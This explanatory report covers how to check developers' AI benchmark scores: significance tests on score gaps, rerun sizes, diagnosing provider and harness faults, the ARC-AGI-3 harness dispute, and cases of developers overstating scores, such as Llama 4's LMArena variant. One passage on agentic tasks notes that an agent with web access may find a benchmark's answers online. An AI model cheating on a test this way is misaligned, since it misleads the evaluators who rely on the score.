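Because Epoch AI rounded its standard error, the run-to-run error could be from 1.3 to 1.5 points, and *z* from 0.8 to 0.9. An error of this size is plausible. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, reports standard deviations below 2 points across eight runs of each of its GPQA evaluations.

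The corrected *z* is still far from significant, but it depends heavily on how many runs OpenAI made. If OpenAI's 85.7% was also an average of 16 runs, the standard error of the gap would be 0.5 points and *z* would be 2.5, which is significant. Developers often don't report the number of runs, so readers may not be able to tell whether a rerun differs significantly from the reported score.

Even then, the 90% interval for the difference would be 0.4 to 2.0 points, well inside a margin of 3, so the difference would be statistically significant but the scores would be equivalent for practical purposes. For example, *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports a detectable difference between the two languages for four models, but no gap was larger than 4.8 points and all four passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10.

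The correction also affects the test of the average gap, which is 1.1 points across the seven developers. If each gap has a run-to-run error of about 2 points, which allows for less consistent models than GPT-5, the average has an error of 2/√7, or about 0.8. That gives a *z* of 1.5, compared with 1.1 using Epoch AI's standard errors, and neither is significant.

#### A second rerun of GPT-5

Another published result shows that the size of the error can decide whether a gap passes as chance. *VeRA* (2026), a study that generates variations of existing test questions, also ran the original 198 questions. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort averaged 81.9% over five runs, 3.8 points below OpenAI's score. Dividing this gap by Epoch AI's standard error of 2.2 gives a *z* of 1.7, which passes as chance. *z* rises to 2.5 if the error includes only run-to-run variation, still assuming that OpenAI ran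 the test once.

An evaluator should compare the two outside results with each other before treating this as evidence against OpenAI. The Epoch AI and *VeRA* scores differ by 2.6 points (*z* of about 3.7), although neither group had a commercial reason to favour GPT-5. At least one difference in set-up must therefore have affected the scores. Epoch AI acknowledged that its comparison would miss any systematic bias in its own method, as would every test that treats one rerun as the true score.

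#### Measuring the run-to-run error

Evaluators don't have to infer *v* from rounded figures if they have the result of every run on every question. Let *x̂*ᵢ be the share of *K* runs in which the model got question *i* right. Then, with at least two runs,

*v* ≈ (*K*/(*K* − 1)) × the average of *x̂*ᵢ(1 − *x̂*ᵢ)

Wang shows that this is far more precise than calculating the spread of a few overall scores, which ignores most of the data. For its own GPQA Diamond runs, Epoch AI publishes logs of each answer and how it was graded, so outsiders can make this calculation too. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements standard methods for comparing models from question-level results.

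Question-level results would also show whether the assumption of 16 runs is right. For Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI's standard errors are about as large as a single run would give, so it may have run each of these models only once. If so, the calculation for GPT-5 cannot be repeated for them.

### Gaps too large for chance

Some discrepancies are too large for these refinements to change the conclusion. On FrontierMath, OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini, while Glazer gave 11% for Epoch AI's own test. If OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290, as they did for o3, the standard errors are 3.5 and 1.8 points, and the combined error is 3.9. The gap of 21 points then gives a *z* of 5.3, which chance would produce less than once in a million comparisons. If OpenAI had used only 100 problems, *z* would still be 4.2.

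OpenAI reported a score of 25% for o3, while BusinessGhana reported that Epoch AI measured about 10%. The standard errors are 3.2 and 1.8 points, which gives a *z* of 4.1. Chance would produce a gap this large about once in 20,000 comparisons. The general formula for two scores applies to both models because the problem sets were different. But the sets probably overlapped, so the true error of the difference is likely smaller and the evidence against chance even stronger.

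In an older case, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI measured 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. By the method Epoch AI used for the eight models, *z* is 3.3, and a gap that large would occur by chance in about 1 in 1,000 comparisons. If we count only run-to-run noise, *z* rises to about 5, but this figure is rough because Epoch AI rounded the standard error to a whole point.

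The eight-model table includes only one model per developer. Anthropic's is Opus 4.1, so the table omits Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Epoch AI had already found a large discrepancy. The comparison supports the claim that reported GPQA scores are often close to independent ones, but it cannot show how often they are far apart.

A large *z* only rules out chance. It doesn't show whether the harness, the prompt, the model version or a false claim caused the difference.

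### How many questions and runs a test needs

An evaluator can calculate before spending any money whether a rerun could settle the matter. Let *δ* be the smallest gap worth detecting, as a proportion (0.05 for 5 points). For the same model on the same questions, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v*(1/*K*ᵣ + 1/*K*ₑ)/*δ*²

This gives the number of questions needed to detect the gap 80% of the time. The table uses the *v* calculated for GPT-5, about 0.037, and rounds the number of questions to the nearest ten. The row for different questions assumes scores near 85%.

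| Test | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions, one run each | 5,140 | 820 | 210 |
| Same questions, one run each | 1,470 | 240 | 60 |
| Same questions, one developer run and 16 reruns | 780 | 130 | 30 |
| Same questions, eight runs each | 180 | 30 | 10 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed. The smallest entries are rough, because the formula uses an approximation that is poor for a few dozen questions or fewer. Testing a less consistent model also takes more questions. If Epoch AI ran Llama 4 Maverick 16 times, its *v* is nearly twice GPT-5's, so every entry for the same questions would nearly double.

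On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the smallest gap that one run by each side can reliably detect is about 5.5 points. Sixteen reruns by the evaluator lower this to 4.0, but no number of reruns can lower it below about 3.9, because the noise in the developer's single run remains. If the developer also averaged eight runs, eight reruns would be enough to detect a gap of 2 points. An evaluator who suspects a small overstatement should therefore ask the developer for its other runs before doing more of their own.

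These figures apply only to reruns of one model. Comparing two models is harder because they do well on different questions. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that running each model ten times instead of once would reduce the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Small benchmarks need many runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found that scores on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics test, could vary by up to 15 points between runs. With 30 questions and GPT-5's *v*, one run by each side could reliably detect only gaps of 14 points or more.

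Showing agreement takes slightly more data. If the true gap is zero, an evaluator can replace *δ* with the margin and add about 9% to the number of questions. Singh's table gives a lower requirement, 749 GPQA questions to show that a compressed model is within 2 points of its original. But Singh's formula gives an 80% chance of passing each one-sided test, and the model has only a 60% chance of passing both, as it must. Raising the chance of passing both to 80% would take about 1,040 questions.

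GPQA Diamond is no longer a good way to detect overstated scores for the newest models. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page says the company has stopped running the test on new releases because scores are so close to the maximum. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers. A developer could overstate that score by at most 3.7 points. The formulas are also unreliable with so few errors, so an evaluator should count the questions on which the two runs differ and use an exact test.

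Anyone who checks many scores should also expect false alarms. At the 5% level, about one in 20 accurate scores will appear significantly different from its rerun. An evaluator should repeat the test with new runs before publishing a discrepancy that barely passes the threshold.

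## Finding out why two scores differ

When a gap is too large for chance, the two tests must have differed in some way. An evaluator can look for the difference by matching the developer's conditions one at a time, rerunning the test after each change and recording how far the score moves. A sensible order is:

1. the model: the same version, with no other model answering in its place
2. the questions: the same version and the same selection
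3. the API and the provider that hosts the model
4. the harness, including the prompt
5. the test-time compute: reasoning level, token limits and number of attempts
6. the grader

A mismatch early in the list makes the later checks useless. For example, there is no point comparing prompts if the two sides tested different models. The grader comes last because it works on finished answers, but an evaluator who has both sides' answers can regrade them first with almost no effort.

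### Sorting the failures

Before paying for a rerun, the evaluator should sort the failed questions by type of failure: a wrong answer, an empty or cut-off answer, a refusal, an answer the grading program could not read, or a request that ended in an error message. The number of failures of each type limits how much of the score gap that type can explain. Suppose a model scores 8 points below the developer's figure on 200 questions, and five of its answers were cut off. Cut-offs then explain at most 2.5 of the 8 points, and only if the model would otherwise have got all five right. Sorting will not reveal a fault that makes every answer slightly worse, such as a reasoning setting that the provider ignores.

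Rerunning only the failed questions saves money but biases the result. A model that solves a certain kind of question half the time will pass about half of the ones it failed earlier on a second try, even if nothing has changed. The evaluator should rerun the whole set or a random sample that includes earlier successes.

### The model and the questions

API responses usually name the model that answered, so the evaluator can compare that name with the one the developer gives. For Claude Fable 5, the evaluator also has to search the logs for requests that fell back to Opus 4.8. With an open model, a matching name isn't enough, because the host may have compressed the weights or may run the model with faulty software or an outdated template for formatting conversations. Epoch AI notes that methods exist for detecting compression from outside, but they require a correctly working local copy,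 knowledge of the host's software and control of settings such as the random seed, which not all hosts offer.

To compare the questions, the evaluator needs their identifiers and exact wording. If the two sides get similar scores on the questions they share, and the gap comes from questions that only one side ran, the choice of questions caused the gap.

For agentic tasks, the computer environment can affect the score. When it is broken, the same tasks tend to fail for every model with the same error. An agent with web access may also find the original dataset online, and the log then shows it visiting a page that hosts the answers. Epoch AI considers the effect small unless the environment is broken or lets the agent cheat on many tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI left 23 SWE-bench Verified problems out of o3's evaluation because of infrastructure issues.

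### The API and the provider

An open model's score can depend more on which company hosts it than on anything else. Epoch AI ran five open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else constant and averaging four runs. If a request still failed after three retries, Epoch counted it as a wrong answer. Every model's score varied with the provider, though by different amounts. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, paid for the runs on its platform.

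The logs pointed to several faults:

| Fault | Sign in the logs | Where Epoch AI found it |
|---|---|---|
| Too many requests for the provider | Rate-limit errors instead of answers | Several providers, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter |
| Empty or cut-off answers | The text stops before the token limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer and others |
| A lower token limit than advertised | Long answers stop short of the limit the evaluator set | SiliconFlow, Cerebras and others |
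| Timeout | No answer after a fixed time, by default 10 minutes | A few responses |
| Endless repetition | The same passage repeats until the token limit | Rare |
| Ignored reasoning setting | All reasoning levels perform the same | gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter |

Counting errors as wrong answers makes sense when the evaluation is testing the provider. For its published benchmark scores, Epoch AI instead ensures that no errors remain, except in extreme cases. Two evaluators using these different rules can report different scores from the same provider, so the record should include the rule for errors.

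Rerunning the benchmark on the developer's own API helps show whether another host caused the difference, because a fault at that host should not appear there. But Epoch AI warns that developers' APIs often have weaker data security than third-party hosts, which matters if the questions are private.

Even one provider may offer several APIs for the same model, and the choice of API may affect the score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses API. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own API and the Chat Completions format that most providers support. The test was tau-bench, in which a model acts as a customer service agent. MiniMax measured this itself and has an interest in steering customers to its own API, but an effect of that size is believable on a task with many turns, because an API can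 lose information between turns.

### The harness, the compute and the grader

On a simple test, the prompt is unlikely to explain the difference between two scores. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond with different prompts, a range about as wide as the variation when it repeated one set-up. The harness is a likelier cause on agentic tests, where it has produced differences of up to 11 and 15 points on SWE-bench Verified. A badly suited harness may show up in the logs as rejected tool calls, runs that end at a step limit, or a model that repeats work because the harness has dropped the earlier results.

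Two tests with "the same harness" may also have used different versions of it. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* describes the June 2026 change to its standard instructions. The new instructions explicitly invited models to carry information forward with each move and clarified that the harness would play the last move a model mentioned. Either change could help a model that had misunderstood the old instructions. Outsiders can measure the effect of such changes on the public games with ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, which runs different prompts or model versions on the same games and records each run.

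The number of tokens per answer is the clearest sign of a difference in test-time compute. If the developer's answers average 60,000 tokens and the evaluator's average 15,000, the two probably used different reasoning levels or token limits. The evaluator should also count how many runs ended at the limit. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, and it dropped providers that could not supply that many.

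A faulty grader marks correct answers as wrong, and a person can find these errors by reading a sample of the graded answers. If an AI model does the grading, the evaluator can isolate its effect by regrading the stored answers with the judge the developer used. On DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, changing the judge alone could move scores by 10 to 25 points. Tau-bench uses a second model to play the customer. Changing that model changes the conversation, so the evaluator has to rerun the test instead of regrading the stored answers.

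Several small causes can add up to a gap even if none is detectable alone. Five differences worth 1.5 points each would make a 7.5-point gap, but on GPQA Diamond each one would look like noise. If no single change closes the gap, the evaluator should match every known condition at once. If the gap then disappears, the causes are among those conditions, though the evaluator still won't know how much each one contributed.

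### GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3

In July 2026, OpenAI used this kind of diagnosis to dispute a verified score. ARC Prize had measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, players get no instructions. They have to learn from their earlier moves, so the benchmark depends far more on memory than one made of separate questions does.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled that Sol, a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly on 2D puzzle games. ARC Prize had analyzed GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 by writing a winning strategy for each public game and using AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it. Following that example, OpenAI's researchers read records of Sol's attempts. They saw similar problems in Sol, which spent a long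 time on each move and made little progress. OpenAI traced much of this confusion to two features of the official harness.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them. But if it worked out on move 20 that a switch opened a door and didn't put this in a note, it had to work it out again on move 21.

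Second, the harness used rolling truncation, which dropped the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A full ARC-AGI-3 board has 64 × 64 cells, or at least 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold about 40 boards, but some games run to hundreds of boards.

OpenAI replaced both features with settings that it uses in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. With retained reasoning, each request refers to the previous response, and the API restores the model's earlier private reasoning along with the visible conversation. With compaction, a summary replaces a conversation that grows too long, and the model continues the game from there. A rule that the model discovered early can therefore remain in the summary after the original boards are gone.

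On the 25 public games, OpenAI reported 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with the two settings. Sol also wrote about a sixth as many tokens with them, so the improvement did not come from longer reasoning. Bad reasoning and repeated memory loss can look much the same in a transcript, so OpenAI could tell them apart only by changing the settings and running the games again.

OpenAI did not publish a separate score for each setting, so its figures don't show how much each setting contributed. OpenAI also ran the test in its own implementation of the harness, on games that anyone can study in advance.

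### Why 38.3% stands alone

The four scores in the dispute came from different tests:

| Model | Score | Games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Semi-private | Official |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | Public | Official |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | Public | OpenAI's, with both settings |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Semi-private | Official |

The 7.8% and 38.3% scores come from different games and different harnesses. Only the comparison of 13.3% with 38.3% isolates the effect of the harness, which is 25 percentage points on the public games.

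Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. This is odd, because ARC Prize says the public games are harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private ones. Sol may have had some advantage on the published games, but the difference could also be due to chance. If each game counts equally and is scored between 0 and 100%, the standard error of the difference could be as high as 7.7 points with 25 public and 55 semi-private games, which would make a gap of 5.5 points unremarkable.

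The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. A fair comparison would need Sol's score on the semi-private games with OpenAI's settings. If the settings added the same 25 points there, Sol would reach about 33% and beat Opus 5, but if they multiplied its score by the same factor, 2.9, it would reach about 22% and lose. We can't tell from OpenAI's experiment which is right, and ARC Prize still listed GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in late November. The effort levels also differed, since ARC Prize had tested Opus 5 only at High effort and OpenAI tested Sol at maximum effort.

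Opus 5's score also depended on its harness. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, says it reached 99.95% with Opus 5 by letting the model search a log of past boards and write its own programs. Since only ARC Prize can run the semi-private games, this result must be from the public ones. It measures Opus 5 together with tools that neither the model in ARC Prize's official test nor the human testers had.

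ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline, not just on how many games the player wins. A player who finishes every level can therefore still lose points for taking too many actions. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, even though humans can solve all of them.

### The product or a common test

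OpenAI argues that a test should match the product people use. It trains its models to rely on private reasoning that stays in the conversation, and it deploys them that way. The official harness therefore tested Sol under conditions that OpenAI had not trained it for and that ChatGPT and Codex users would not encounter. OpenAI says it had seen the same problem before, when outside evaluators used generic harnesses that dropped reasoning messages. OpenAI's argument is a strong one for a buyer. However, OpenAI looked for better settings after seeing a low score, and a developer has less reason to look for faults that make its score too high.

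ARC Prize argues that a shared, minimal harness makes models comparable. If every company brings its own memory system, a higher score may reflect better software around the model. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the minimal harness, which gives the model all the necessary information and leaves it to decide what to write down. Outsiders can also read these notes, whereas ARC Prize can't see the private reasoning that OpenAI's API carries forward.

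But the same harness may handicap some models more than others. It handicaps a model that keeps its plans in private reasoning far more than one whose developer trained it to write thorough notes. People also disputed whether the July tests were run under equal conditions. According to The Decoder, the dispute was over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style API without features that Anthropic's API already offered.

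François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. He ruled out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose API settings if they were not made for ARC-AGI-3 and were available to every API customer. Both of OpenAI's settings meet those conditions. The Decoder took this as a concession that ARC Prize's score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he would accept this if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

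### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

ARC Prize adopted both approaches in September 2026. It kept the minimal version, now called the Standard harness, and added a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves private reasoning and uses compaction. It then ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with each harness at six reasoning levels:

| Reasoning level | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
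|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

This is much better evidence than OpenAI's July result, because ARC Prize, which maintains the benchmark, ran the same model on the same unpublished games. It ran each combination only once, but every difference is at least 35 points. As with Sol, the extra memory also saved work. The Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens across the public and semi-private games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same level.

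The familiar pair of scores, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, compares maximum effort with high effort. At the same effort level, switching to the Provider Adapter adds 35.9 points at maximum and 45.1 at high. The effect of changing one setting can depend on the others, so the order of changes matters. Suppose one evaluator reports 17.5%, using the Standard harness at low effort, and another reports 98.6%, using the Provider Adapter at maximum. If the first evaluator raises the effort and then changes the harness, effort seems to account for 45.2 points and the harness for 35.9. In the opposite order, the harness seems to account for 80.5 points and effort for 0.6. Evaluators who attribute part of a difference to one setting should therefore report the other settings, and test both orders if the budget allows.

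The bottom row may help separate the effects of the two settings that OpenAI had changed together. If "none" turns private reasoning off, the Provider Adapter had no private reasoning to preserve, so most of the 61.5 points must have come from compaction or another difference between the harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra also scored higher at "none" than at low effort. Perhaps without private reasoning it wrote more of its thinking into notes, which the harness kept. ARC Prize doesn't explain this result, but its published notes would be the place to check.

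Astra's improvement over Sol also depends on the harness. With the Standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, a very large gain. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% combines the effect of the new harness with the model's progress. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this mistake in its own coverage.

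### The November results

ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3 (November 17, 2026) and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% (November 9, 2026). The same column includes Sol's 7.78%, and the table doesn't name the harness for any score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that a result may come from either harness, so a reader has to check which one was used before comparing two entries.

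Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the missing Standard scores for three models:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal gives only the Standard score for Fable 5.2. The 97.7% in ARC Prize's table is presumably the Provider Adapter score, since it is far above the Standard score.

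GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest with the Provider Adapter, but Fable 5.2 does with the Standard harness. Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon score almost the same with the Provider Adapter but differ by more than 30 points with the Standard harness. These results support both sides of the July dispute. The Standard harness reveals large differences between models that no longer show up with the Provider Adapter, where scores are bunched near 100%. But it lowers Gemini 4 Argon's score by about 48 points and Fable 5.2's by only about 17, so a low Standard score may be a poor guide to how a model performs with its usual memory features.

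### An error, a different question or no explanation

A gap is due to an error when one side's test did not work as that side intended, for example because a provider ignored the reasoning setting or cut answers short. The remedy is to fix the fault, run the test again and replace the score. The evaluator should also check earlier results from the same provider or grader, because the fault may have affected other models' scores.

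In other cases both tests worked as intended but measured different things. ARC Prize learned how much the Standard harness lowered OpenAI's scores but kept it to measure how models perform with a minimal interface. Neither 62.7% nor 99.9% is a mistake, but their average wouldn't correspond to any real test. Each score should appear with the name of its harness. A buyer should prefer the score measured under conditions closest to the planned use, and someone ranking models should use one harness throughout.

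The same setting can be an error in one test and a deliberate choice in another. If an evaluator meant to measure GPT-5.6 Sol as ChatGPT users experience it, discarding its reasoning would be an error. It helps to write down a test's purpose before running it, so that nobody can decide afterwards whether the setting behind a score gap was an error or a deliberate choice.

Some gaps remain unexplained because the evaluator can't match the developer's conditions. Epoch AI never established which setting made its GPQA Diamond score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ from Anthropic's, and it couldn't test its explanations for the FrontierMath gap because it didn't have the December version of o3. A plausible cause remains a hypothesis until someone changes that condition and the score moves by roughly the size of the gap.

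When no such test is possible, the evaluator should publish the size of the difference, the conditions that matched, the causes reruns ruled out and the details the developer has not supplied. An entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could read, "The developer reported 65%, and an independent rerun scored 55%. The difference is too large to be explained by chance. The developer's prompt and temperature are unknown." This entry leaves the cause open, and the developer can supply the missing information by publishing those settings.

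## Deciding how far to believe a score that has not been checked

When nobody outside the company has tested a model, there is no second score to compare with the first. An editor or buyer can still forecast what an independent test would find from how far similar scores have moved in the past. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Name the result to forecast, such as the score Epoch AI would get with its standard harness.
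2. Collect past cases in which a developer and an outsider scored the same model on the same kind of benchmark.
3. Subtract the outside score from the reported score in each case, and calculate the mean and standard deviation of these gaps.
4. Subtract the mean gap from the new score, and put a range around the result.

The answer depends largely on which cases are chosen in the second step. SPAR graded its pairs of scores by whether the model, benchmark version and test method all matched, and an editor can do the same. Pooling very different benchmarks gives a useless forecast. The 194 SPAR pairs had an average gap of 5 points and a typical spread of about 11, so a reported 60% could become anything from 33% to 77%. Sorting cases by country would not help much, because SPAR found no significant difference between US and Chinese developers. Comparable cases are also scarce. *About This Project*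 (Donahue, 2026), the project's own description, reports that only 15 of more than 400 benchmarks have enough cross-checked data.

### A public multiple-choice test

GPQA Diamond has the best record. The seven developer-reported scores that Epoch AI checked were 1.1 points above its own on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0. If the gaps follow a bell curve and the new model resembles the earlier ones, the next gap should fall in this range 95% of the time:

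mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation and *n* is the number of cases. The multiplier *t* is 2.45 instead of the usual 1.96 because seven cases give only a rough estimate of the true spread. The range is 1.1 ± 2.6, or −1.5 to 3.8 points. For a reported score of 90%, the forecast is therefore about 89%, with a range of roughly 86% to 91.5%.

This range depends heavily on which cases are included. The seven cases exclude Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a gap of 10 points. Adding it raises the mean gap to 2.3 points and the standard deviation to 3.3, and widens the forecast for a reported 90% to between 80% and 96%. One reason to leave it out is that it is an older model and Epoch AI has found closer agreement since. But other reruns suggest that the range without it is slightly too narrow. The *VeRA* rerun of GPT-5 came out 3.8 points below OpenAI's score, at the edge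 of the range. In a forum post, *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a user reported scores 3 to 4 points below Google's for two Gemini models, though Epoch AI's gap for one of them was only 1.6 points.

### Agentic and private benchmarks

The known gaps between developers' scores and outside scores are larger for long agentic tasks and private benchmarks, but there are fewer known cases. On FrontierMath, the outside scores for o3 and o3-mini were 15 and 21 points below OpenAI's. According to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a blog summary of the tests, OpenAI reported 76.3% for GPT-5.1 on SWE-bench Verified and Epoch AI measured 68%, though the harness alone can change a score on that benchmark by up to 15 points.

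Suppose a developer reports 60% on a benchmark of this kind. Subtracting gaps of 8 to 21 points gives 39% to 52%. But people write about large gaps and tend to ignore small ones, so the forecast should allow for the possibility that there is no gap. A fair statement would be "probably no higher than 60%, and possibly as low as 40%". This range is a judgement, not a 95% interval, because all three cases involve one developer and only two benchmarks.

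For a low reported score, the forecast should use ratios instead. The released o3 scored about 40% of its reported figure and o3-mini about a third, so a reported 12% might become 4% or 5%.

Developers' scores on hard tests can also hold up, as OpenAI's 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 did with the Provider Adapter harness. But using that score to predict the result with the Standard harness would have given a forecast 37 points too high, so a forecast has to start by naming the harness.

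The US government has also checked Chinese developers' models, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek found that the company's scores differed from measured ones, particularly in software engineering, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Later that year, CAISI measured Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking at 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified and DeepSeek V3.1 at 54.8%. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, harness and token limits, so these figures are poor evidence that the developers exaggerated their scores.

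### Llama 4 and private testing on LMArena

Some announced scores are misleading because they come from a different model than the one customers get. Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with a score from LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), a website that rates models using visitors' votes on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta attributed the rating of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the version Meta released ranked 32nd, although many of the models in between had similar ratings.

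LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to voters. The site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which Llama 4 tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Meta denied training on test questions. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. Yet Meta's GPQA score for Maverick was only 2.8 points above Epoch AI's. A developer can publish both a sound score and a misleading one in the same launch, so its record on one benchmark is weak evidence about another.

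*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena before the Llama 4 launch. The site let a few companies test many versions and publish only the best result. To see how much luck alone could add, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them.

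Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so chance could easily produce a 17-point difference. But a company that picks the highest rating benefits from that luck. With the same margin of error, the best of 27 identical copies would be rated more than 20 points too high on average. The paper's simulation is harder to use because the paper reports the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their opinion of the site.

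### Reflection 70B

In September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's top open-source model. Outsiders could download the model, and their tests did not reproduce the scores he had reported. Shumer apologised five days after the announcement, according to Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*.

A month later, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, published corrected scores and blamed a bug in the evaluation code. VentureBeat (2024) lists both sets:

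| Benchmark | Announced | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| IFEval | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| HumanEval | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| GPQA | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| MMLU | 89.9% | 90.9% |

Two scores rose after the correction, which fits a mistake better than a deliberate attempt to raise every number. But the corrected scores also came from the people behind the model, so they aren't independent results. Some users suspected that the public API had been passing on answers from Anthropic's Claude. Chaudhary denied this, and many outsiders remained sceptical. The case is most useful for judging a surprising claim from a small company with no record of accurate scores. The Decoder reports a more recent example, IQuest-Coder, which beat much larger models on SWE-bench until an outside developer found that the test environment was apparently misconfigured.

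### Outside scores that were too low

A comparison set also needs cases in which the independent evaluator was wrong. Artificial Analysis at first gave Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model than Maverick, 36 points on its index. It then began accepting multiple-choice answers worded as "The best answer is A", which raised Scout's score to 43 and Maverick's by only one point. Anyone who had treated Scout's first score as correct would have concluded that Meta's scores were much too high.

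CAISI avoided a similar mistake with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, by using Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. It had earlier reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These reproduced scores support the narrow forecast for public question-and-answer tests.

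### Reasons for trust and for doubt

Developers have good reasons not to invent a score. Customers and researchers will test the model as soon as they can, and a company caught inventing a score will find it harder to sell its next model. A false score could also expose the company to legal claims from customers or investors, which is a larger risk if it is about to sell shares.

These pressures are strongest when outsiders can soon run the same model on the same test. Outsiders exposed Reflection 70B and the Maverick ranking within days. The pressures are much weaker for unreleased models and for benchmarks that the developer keeps to itself. Forlini found that Astra's published rate on OpenAI's own hallucination benchmark went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% within about a day of launch. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's system card doesn't even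 give the number of questions in that benchmark.

The same pressures also do little to stop a developer from choosing favourable settings. A draft of the Astra launch post gave 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the published post gave a score above 99.9%. ARC Prize measured 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may have swapped one real result for a better one, which would fit its stated rule of reporting the best score at any effort. In another row, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it might reverse the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

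Developers can also train a model for a particular test without using any of its questions. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on different mixtures of data. When conversations from the Arena made up 70% of the mixture instead of none, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test closely related to the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little, so the higher ArenaHard score, though real, would have been a poor guide to the model's general ability.

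### How accurate scores can mislead

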